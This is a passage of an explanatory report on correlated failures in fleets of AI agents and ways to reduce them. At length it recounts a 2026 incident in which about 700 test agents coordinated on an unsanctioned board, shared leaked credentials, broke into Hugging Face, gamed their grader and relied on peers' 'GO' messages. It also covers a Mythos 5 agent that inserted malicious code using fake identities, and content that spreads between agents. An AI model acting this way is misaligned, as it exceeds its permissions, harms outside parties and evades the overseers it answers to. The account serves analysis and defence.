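Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk real but limited. Finding content that spreads takes effort, and content that works on one model may fail on another. Developers' existing defences against manipulation also help, since harmful content has to get past them. Attackers often have easier options. In a typical coding team, one compromised agent gives access to the shared computer, and on a social network it may be simpler to post the same message a thousand times. The researchers expect this to change if companies build larger networks in which outsiders can reach the agents with valuable permissions only through several other agents.

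Anderson accepts that the risks in that study look easy to mitigate, but suggests that this might partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. A realistic simulation would need content that resembles the ideas that actually arise and spread among working agents. He also thinks the hidden biases that Weckbecker and colleagues studied are much harder to filter or monitor.

His objection seems right about what the warning proves. Much of the content in *Mind Viruses* was written in a strange, science-fiction style about protocols, memory and awakening, and included explicit requests for agents to copy it. A warning about ideas that spread themselves fits such content well. It fits much less well with a note on how a colleague got past a failing test, which an agent might adopt because it is useful and repeat because colleagues share such tips. The experiment by Wu and colleagues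 supports this, since agents readily continued harmful work that looked like part of the job. But none of these studies tested the warning against content that looks like ordinary work, so it might still help there.

Anderson also suspects, though he calls this speculative, that groups of agents will drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent that needs more help has more reason to recruit. Ambition would raise R by increasing the number of contacts, but harmful content would reduce it, since the experiments found that such content lowers the chance of adoption. An ambitious and harmful goal could therefore spread faster or slower than a modest one, depending on which effect is larger.

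Finding content that spreads between agents can be cheap, so cost offers limited reassurance. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for content that spread on GPT-OSS-120B took 109 test runs and $1.71 in calls to that model. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 runs and about $199. Neither figure includes the cost of the AI agent that ran the search. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that self-copying instructions emerged while it was training its models against attacks, with no effect outside simulated tools.

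A model that resists planted instructions on its own may not resist them in a network. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to planted instructions in a simulated marketplace. It also reports that in tests of agent networks, single malicious messages spread from agent to agent and even GPT-5 struggled. The two results involve different models as well as different settings, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to the network.

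Monoculture gives the warning another weakness. If the wholesaler gives the same paragraph to 1,000 agents on the same model, the agents will still share vulnerabilities, so content that gets past the warning in one agent will probably get past it in many of the others.

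## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report both came out on 26 August.

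Each agent in ExploitGym receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

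| Date (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes follow, and a first message board develops. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which erases the board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | An agent stuck on its task asks for help on a new board. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
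| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11 July | One agent reads data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join in. That afternoon another runs its own commands there. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stop running at once. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain. |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. OpenAI notices unusual activity on 19 July, connects it to the break-in the next day, and says so publicly on 21 July. |

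OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the first board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the July outage, responders repaired the faults they had found, but the leaders in charge did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face cut off access. An AI model that helped with the investigation identified eleven agents as the main coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but don't know what it was. We therefore can't tell how much further the attack would have gone.

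### What spread on the board

Findings spread fastest. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. After one agent read data from Hugging Face's servers, another repeated the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed days before the attack. The mistake was understandable because the published version of ExploitGym does check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents read the published paper, and others learned of the supposed check from the board, so the belief had a common cause and also spread as a cascade.

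The agents were quite good at using the board to correct other errors. When their computing environments began to restart unexpectedly, an early theory was that they were short of memory. Other agents reported restarts without any shortage, and the theory lost support. The belief about grading was much harder to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed, and even a thousand agents discussing the question could lack the evidence to settle it.

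Agents that had already seen a flag by a forbidden route called themselves "poisoned" and assumed that they would fail whatever they did. This belief made some of them more willing to take risks. Other agents then urged them to risk or end their own runs in experiments that might help the group, and several agreed.

Assignments also spread from agent to agent. About ten hours after the board began, the board's founder gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. No person had put this second agent in charge, but it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it recruited often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to the second agent.

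Agents could mistake such messages for permission. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that this would be unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right to approve the action than the first.

One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". By joining, it could give the next agent a slightly stronger excuse to do the same, although no agent had given a new reason to think the attack acceptable.

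Most agents gave more practical reasons. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. Still, most agents seem to have expected the attack to help with their own tasks. Peers may have influenced them more by showing them an opportunity than by asking for help.

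*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes the process as the replication of ideas rather than agents, with visible successes persuading others to join. This fits the sudden rise on 11 July, but a success also gave the other agents a method they could use, so agents that needed no persuading would have joined at the same moment. The number of agents that joined after each post would therefore be a poor estimate of the reproduction number.

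### Agents that declined or objected

Some agents refused to take part. One saw that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical". OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Other agents objected to particular tactics. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. Another agent obtained a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either but continued with the rest of the attack.

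These refusals did little to slow the attack because the messages were on a board, where every other agent could still read them. In a chain, one agent can stop a message by refusing to pass it on.

No agent is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting what they saw, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

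### What the investigators could examine

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the outside analysis and limited it to 7–13 July. (The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from the week in July.) The analysis left out the months when the agents first learned to use message boards and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

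OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and their stated reasons for doing it. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

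The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They couldn't read them all, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to summarize them. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they doubted that they would have noticed. They also thought that its summaries might exaggerate how generous and well coordinated the agents were, so accounts of those qualities deserve particular caution.

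They also could not run the main model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) states that the company had deactivated it and restricted it from research access. As a result, nobody could change one condition at a time to see whether the agents would behave differently, and much of the evidence on causes comes from OpenAI's reviews of its own training records.

### Competing explanations

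A shared disposition in the main model is one plausible cause. OpenAI found that attempts to probe computer systems beyond the limits of a task became more common during one of the training runs behind that model. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of them. The model was also trained while the first board existed, so erasing the board's messages on 6 July could not undo what the model had already learned.

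On 8 July, agents set up two new boards a few hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Later, two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and then another agent visibly copied the idea. Agents running on the same model had also made matching choices in Anthropic's experiments. At least some of the resemblance between the attackers must therefore have come from what they had in common rather than from imitation.

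But the 95% figure alone doesn't show that agents on the main model were more likely to attack than agents on GPT-5.6 Sol. We would also need to know how many agents were launched on each model. If 95% of all the agents ran on the main model, the two groups could have been equally likely to attack.

Another likely cause is that the agents could not complete some tasks. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task (93/198 compared with 7/700). Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

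The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had found some correct answers by unintended routes. An impossible task better explains why an agent would look for another way to pass than why it would break into another company.

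Peer influence could explain that further step. The agent that waited for "GO" changed its mind after reading a message, which is stronger evidence of peer influence than many agents acting alike. But this is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish, and the agent was already considering the action.

Training agents to cooperate may have made them easier to influence. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among themselves through an official tool, and it believes this led them to improvise their own channels when the tool was unavailable. During the training run it examined, the more serious kinds of unauthorised messages, such as those sharing data, rose sharply, although unauthorised messages did not become more common overall. Anderson writes that OpenAI also believes this training helped make agents defer to one another. That is plausible, since a helper agent has to accept assignments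 to be useful. Neither August report compares the model with one that had not received this training, which would be a proper test.

These explanations can all be true. An agent inclined to cheat might find the board because its task is hopeless, learn about the attack from its peers, and accept an assignment because it was trained to. The incident would then combine a common cause with a cascade, and removing any one of these conditions might have made it smaller.

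### The selection problem

Anderson cautions that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the board. If so, the participation figures alone cannot show how many agents the board persuaded to join the attack. Suppose that 1,200 of 20,000 agents were looking for ways to cheat, that only these agents found the board, and that 700 of them then joined the attack. The totals would be the same whether the board persuaded 700 reluctant agents or all 700 would have attacked Hugging Face without persuasion as soon as they had the means.

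The investigators' data can't separate these possibilities. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because the agents in them had used the board, and an earlier, smaller set because the transcripts showed signs of the break-in. The investigators had no comparison group of agents that were equally inclined to cheat but had never seen the board. Anderson adds that the same selection may explain why no agent reported the attack, since the agents most likely to report it may never have gone looking.

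Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Many had been working on other ways to cheat and switched when a method for getting into Hugging Face appeared. The board therefore clearly influenced which rules they broke, even if they had already been willing to break some. It also supplied credentials and methods that most of them hadn't found themselves.

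Researchers could measure how the board affected agents' willingness to join by giving the same tasks to three groups of agents in a sealed environment. One group would have no board, one would have a board with only technical findings, and one would have a board with both technical findings and messages that others had joined. If the second and third groups behaved alike, those messages would have added little.

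### Separate runs of Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case the same month with a different company's model. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

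One agent also posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with others working on the challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, contained unsanctioned actions. But if some of those agents built on what earlier ones had left, the nine runs are not independent observations of the model's disposition. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity.

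The case makes it less likely that the Hugging Face attack depended on a peculiarity of one OpenAI model. Impossible tasks may make this behaviour more common, but they aren't necessary for it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The role of cooperative training remains unclear, because Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way but has no confirmation.

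AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, whereas OpenAI's did not. AISI also stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. These circumstances and AISI's far smaller number of runs may explain the much smaller scale of its incident as much as any difference between the models does.

### Access, speed and harm

OpenAI had formally delegated little authority to the agents. Each agent could use its own isolated computing environment and install software its task required. Its instructions allowed it to attack only the assigned program, and only through the specified flaw. OpenAI had not given the agents access to Hugging Face or permission to contact each other.

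In practice, the agents could do far more. They reached services that OpenAI's research systems shared, and from there the internet. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that could all make changes on the platform, and posting them on the board gave every agent there the same access. Some agents could also keep working for days, with computing budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's public products.

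According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the main code, but the change never took effect.

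Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because other agents could use what they left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had stored and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

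### How far the case applies to ordinary use

OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, the usual standing instructions, or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. The monitors that read agents' written reasoning weren't running on these tests either.

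In later tests, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not say whether the agents in them received messages from peers. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement after studying the attack.

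If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to all 700 attackers, only seven would have taken part, and they might never have found each other or made the same discoveries. But a public product may run far more agents than the test did, and one agent that posts its success where others can read it could still help many of them.

The wholesaler's agents are unlikely to launch an attack like this, because nobody has told them to look for security flaws or given them days to do it. But the early steps could easily happen there if one of the 200 software agents shared a way to switch off an automatic test that no correct program can pass. The agents already have permission to change the live website once the tests pass, so they could release faulty code to customers without breaking into anything.

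## Ways to reduce joint failure and limit its damage

Remedies for joint failure can make a common cause less likely, limit the spread of faults, or reduce the harm once many agents have failed. Most have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, and several can themselves cause joint failures.

### Choosing models that fail on different inputs

Buying models from two AI companies gives less protection than it seems to, because competitors' models often make the same mistakes. A better approach is to test candidate models together on the buyer's past work.

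Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 old price lists whose correct readings it knows, and its main model misreads 20 of them. The wholesaler wants a second model to read every list, so that a person can check the lists where the two disagree. When both models misread a list, they give the same wrong answer, so nobody notices.

| Second model | Lists it misreads | Errors it shares with the main model | Lists a person must check |
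| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From another company | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Older model from the same company | 30 | 5 | 40 |

The older model lets through only a third as many errors, even though it is less accurate and comes from the same company. However, staff have four times as many lists to check, and an outage at that company would stop both models. The test covers only the kinds of list that suppliers have sent before, so it may miss a new layout that causes the next joint failure.

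Reid and colleagues suggest checking which agents share a base model, training data or prompts, especially where one model evaluates another. They say diversity among agents offers real but limited protection, since a false belief spread through the AI Village even though its agents ran on different companies' models.

A company can also split its agents between models. When all 300 purchasing agents ran on one model, a misread price list led to 240 oversized tape orders, and the clerks could cancel only 180 before the deadline. If half the agents had run on a model that read the list correctly, there would have been about 120 bad orders, and the clerks could have canceled them all. If each model has its own faults, bad mornings will come twice as often, but each will bring half as many bad orders. The average number of bad orders stays the same, but the clerks can cancel each batch before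 the deadline.

### The case for using one model

The strongest reason to use one model for every agent is that the second-best model may be much worse. If the best model fails on 1% of days and the next best on 3%, splitting the 1,000 agents equally between them raises the average from 10 failures a day to 20. If the company can withstand all the agents failing at once, it should use the better model for all of them.

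A single model is also easier to test. Suppose each model has one serious fault that shows up on one input in 500, and the company can run 1,000 tests. If it runs them all on one model, it has an 86% chance of finding the fault. If it runs 500 on each of two models, it has only a 40% chance of finding both faults.

Diversity can even help an attacker when one compromised agent is enough to do the damage, such as deleting the company's database. Suppose each model independently has a 20% chance of being vulnerable to a certain attack. If all the agents run the same model, the attack has a 20% chance of working on at least one of them, but if they are split between two models, the chance rises to 36%. Diversity therefore helps most when the damage depends on how many agents fail.

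Finally, a company can fix every copy of an agent at once. For example, Papadopoulos and colleagues found a short warning that stopped harmful ideas from spreading, and a company could add it to every agent's instructions in minutes. But a bad change would reach every agent just as quickly.

### Releasing updates in stages

A company can release an update to a few agents first, wait, and then extend it to the rest. The trial group has to be large enough to show a problem. If a bad update gives each agent a 5% chance of failing per day, a one-day trial on 10 agents has only a 40% chance of producing any failure, while a trial on 50 agents has a 92% chance.

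A faulty update can do widespread damage when it isn't released in stages, as has happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had been affected. CrowdStrike then said it would release such updates in stages.

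Waiting to install updates can also protect against sabotage. In March 2026 somebody put a backdoor, a hidden way in for attackers, into LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the backdoor stayed in a public software library for three hours, with nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would probably have avoided it. This protection depends partly on others installing sooner and finding the problem.

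Staged release works poorly for faults that take a long time to appear. Microsoft's faulty update ran for more than three months before heavy traffic triggered the defect, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed it. Keeping some servers on the old version would have helped, but old versions also have unpatched security flaws. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a slow release of the fix leaves most of the servers exposed while the trial runs.

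### Making errors and harmful content spread less

Several modest measures against spread can work well together. Suppose each agent that adopts a harmful idea passes it on to 1.6 others on average. A measure that cuts this number by 30% lowers it to 1.12, so the idea can still spread widely. A second measure that independently cuts it by another 30% lowers it to 0.78, so outbreaks die out.

One such measure is to label each claim with its origin, so that agents don't count copies of one report as separate evidence, as they did with the tape shortage. The company can also use the labels to find and correct every record that came from a bad page.

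Reid and colleagues argue that labels would have helped in the AI Village by showing that Sonnet had created the empty file rather than found it. They made this judgement after the event and did not test it. Agents can drop labels when they summarise a record, and attackers can forge them. Labels are safer when the surrounding software attaches them than when agents write them, but a claim with an accurate label can still be false.

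A company can also limit which agents may write to a shared source. The other agents would send proposed changes to an editor, which checks them before other agents rely on them. This keeps many errors out, but an error by the editor reaches everyone and looks trustworthy. The check also delays true warnings. To reduce the delay, the company could let agents see new entries immediately, marked as unconfirmed. It could also give entries an expiry date so that someone has to check old ones again.

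Agents that answer a question together should record their answers before they see anyone else's. Suppose each of five agents is wrong 10% of the time. If four of them always copy the first, the group is wrong 10% of the time. If they answer separately and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if a shared model makes them all wrong on the same questions, answering separately doesn't lower the group's error rate.

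The recorded answers are useful even in that case, because they help show why a group agreed. If all five agents gave the same wrong answer at the start, they probably share a blind spot. If four switched to it later, the error spread during the discussion. The agents still need to talk after recording their answers, since one may know something the others don't.

Fixed forms can make messages between agents safer, and Reid and colleagues count them among the most effective measures for a single company. When an agent ordering tape passed on last December's sales figure, it left out the warning that a week's records might be missing. A form with a required field for missing data would have made that omission harder. Forms don't remove every misunderstanding, because two companies' agents may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

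### Checking authority at each step

An agent that receives a request should confirm that the principal has approved it, and should not treat another agent's message as approval. When it delegates a task, it should pass on only the permissions the next agent needs.

Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

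The same kind of check would have caught the $200,000 tape purchase that a planning agent split into 40 orders of $5,000. The payment agent would have looked up the total the manager had approved. Asking the manager about all 40 payments would work less well, because people soon approve such requests without reading them. It is better for software to compare each request with a record of the manager's decision and ask a person only about exceptions. But if that record is wrong, every agent that relies on it will make the same mistake.

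### Limits for the whole fleet

Limits on individual agents don't prevent large joint losses. Suppose a company has 300 purchasing agents that each usually spend $500 a day but occasionally need $5,000, so it sets each agent's daily limit at $5,000. On a normal day they spend about $150,000 in total, because their busy days fall at different times. If a shared fault makes them all reach their limits on the same day, they spend $1.5 million.

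A limit of $250,000 for the whole group would prevent this and still let any one agent handle a busy day. With individual limits alone, the company would need to set them at $833 per agent to get the same protection, which would block agents whenever they were busy.

The payment system has to check the limit and deduct the money in a single step. If it does these separately, many agents can spend the same remaining balance. For example, suppose the group has spent $200,000 of a $250,000 limit and all 300 agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $50,000 left and places a $5,000 order, which brings the total to $1.7 million.

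A shared limit can also cause a joint outage. If faulty agents use up the budget by 10 a.m., the healthy agents can't buy anything for the rest of the day. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem with a shared allowance for an online service, where each agent has a reason to use as much as it can. They also cite simulations in which AI agents usually exhausted a shared resource, such as a fishery, even though sustainable use was possible. The wholesaler could give each department its own share and reserve some money for urgent orders.

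On a platform that many companies use, per-agent limits are easy to evade because one owner can register many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace over 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. Such a platform would need per-owner limits, which require a reliable way to identify owners.

### Delays and automatic stops

A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. If the wholesaler holds all new orders for 30 minutes before sending them to suppliers, somebody can notice 240 tape orders in the queue. The delay helps only if somebody checks the queue, and it can do harm when an agent needs to act quickly, for example to block a stolen password. The wholesaler could apply the delay only to large or irreversible actions.

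Software can also pause an action when unusually many agents take it at once. Suppose five of the 300 agents order tape on an average morning. If they decide independently, 20 or more will order it on only about one morning in four million. A rule that pauses tape orders at 20 would almost never trigger by chance, and it would have stopped most of the 240 bad orders.

Agents can also act alike for a good reason. If a storm is about to close the roads, they may all be right to buy early, and stopping the whole fleet would block those purchases just when the company most needs stock. It is therefore better to pause only the unusual action and ask a person about it.

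Whether a stop is worth having depends on how often false alarms trigger it. Suppose a joint failure occurs once in 1,000 days and costs $5 million, a stop prevents nearly all of that loss, and each use of the stop costs $100,000 in delayed work. Five false alarms in 1,000 days would cost $500,000, so the stop would be well worth having. One false alarm a week would cost about $14 million over the same period, far more than the failure would.

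The Flash Crash of 2010 shows that automatic stops can both limit a crash and make it worse. According to the US regulators' report, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped end the fall, and prices then began to recover. But many firms' own trading programs had also stopped when prices moved sharply. These stops protected the firms that used them, but they removed so many buyers that some shares briefly traded for a cent.

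A visible threshold can also change behaviour. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended it, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before the limit. This supports Reid and colleagues' advice to keep the exact triggers secret from participants, so that agents can't learn to exploit them. The researchers also suggest slowing activity before stopping it. Agents should restart gradually too, because a thousand agents resuming at once can overload the services they use.

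### People and backups that can take over

Stopping the agents is useful only if the company can manage without them for a while. The wholesaler could switch off its purchasing agents for an hour every few months and have people do the work. This would show whether the staff still know how to do it, and whether the backup systems depend on the same service as the agents. The drills would cost money and delay some orders.

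Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of everyday decisions to people so that they keep their skills. They also recommend a maximum workload for reviewers. When the queue exceeds that limit, the agents should slow down or the company should add staff. Otherwise, reviewers are likely to approve requests faster and with less care as a joint failure develops. The company can measure how carefully reviewers check requests by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

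Reid and colleagues also suggest that stopping an agent should automatically stop any helper agents it has started, and that helpers should expire after a set time in case the stop signal fails to reach them.

### What official guidance recommends

Reid and colleagues organise these measures by who has the power to apply them:

| Setting | Who can act | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation controls all the agents | That organisation | Varied models, labelled sources, limits on the number of agents and their resources |
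| Several organisations share a platform and its rules | Each organisation and the platform | Joint tests, transaction delays, automatic stops across the platform |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents; shared public systems for the rest | Limits on how fast an agent can act, signed tools, shared identity records |

All of these are optional under the framework. The Australian government funded the work, but according to the official copy, publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

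The evidence that these failures happen is stronger than the evidence that the remedies work. Reid and colleagues cite many experiments in which agents mislead each other or agree on wrong answers, but they rely mainly on proposals and comparisons with financial markets when discussing transaction delays and automatic stops. They also note that companies rarely publish their internal failures, so the public record consists mostly of dramatic cases. They see no organisation that could stop a failure from spreading across several platforms on the open internet, and it is unclear whether anyone who tried would have legal protection.

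The security organisation OWASP (2025) published its list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December, with input from over 100 contributors. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* describes the list's purpose as giving defenders a shared vocabulary. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, the entry on cascading failures calls for separating agents from each other, issuing access only when an agent needs it, putting automatic stops between agents that plan and agents that act, and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. The security company Aikido also recommends limiting how fast agents can act and testing multi-step plans before release.

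These measures make sense for cascades, but most wouldn't stop 300 separate agents from misreading the same price list. The evidence has improved since the list came out. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2025 review of agent security described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists known software flaws, vendor warnings and actual breaches. This is good evidence that attackers can compromise agents, but it doesn't show how much the recommended measures would reduce a cascade.

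### Safeguards that fail together

How well several imperfect safeguards work together depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single safeguard.

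Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of using several safeguards. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten. All ten then fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than one safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They considered seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as an AI system pretending to share its developers' goals. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: feedback from people, feedback from another AI model, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

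One proposal is to combine methods with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive system. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and doesn't depend on a judge or on several AI systems checking each other. Together, the two methods would cover nearly all the conditions if they prove compatible, but dangerous generalisation would remain a problem for both.

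These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are inconsistent. In their table, they mark one method, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. Two methods that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, because each might work some of the time under the same conditions.

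The wholesaler's safeguards could also fail together. The company might have one agent review orders, another look for unusual spending, and a third write a daily report for managers. If all three run on the same model and read the same log, a false entry could mislead them all. A fixed spending limit in the payment system doesn't depend on the model or the log, so it could be a better addition than a fourth agent, even if it is much cruder.

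### Why insurance works poorly for joint losses

Insurance normally works by pooling separate risks. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of their AI agents. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 140. Premiums of $10,000 per company cover the average, and another $4,000 per company in reserve covers nearly every bad year.

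If all the companies use one model and suffer the loss together in one year out of 100, the average is the same, but the insurer faces 10,000 claims in that year. It would need $10 billion to pay them all, or $1 million per company. Each company would need that much without insurance, so pooling saves them nothing.

Partial correlation also limits how much pooling can reduce risk. If companies' losses have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the loss per company stays above $31,000 a year, three times the average loss, however many customers the insurer adds.

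Insurers cover some disasters that hit many customers at once. They can balance earthquakes in Japan against hurricanes in Florida, and pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Balancing AI losses across regions is harder when customers in both places use the same model. An insurer could still balance AI losses against unrelated disasters, but it needs to know roughly how large a joint AI loss might be, and there is little history on which to base an estimate.

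Many insurers have responded by limiting their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to many US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available.

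A broad exclusion removes cover for separate mistakes as well as joint ones, even though insurers can pool the separate ones. An insurer could instead cover individual mistakes and cap its total payment for any single event. It would then have to decide which claims belong to one event, which may be hard to prove when the same model misreads different documents at different companies over several weeks. In 2025, for example, the startup Armilla began to offer specialist insurance against AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

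Insurers could also encourage prevention by charging less to companies that have fleet-wide limits or use a less common model. To do this, they would need to know which models their customers use, including those inside third-party software.
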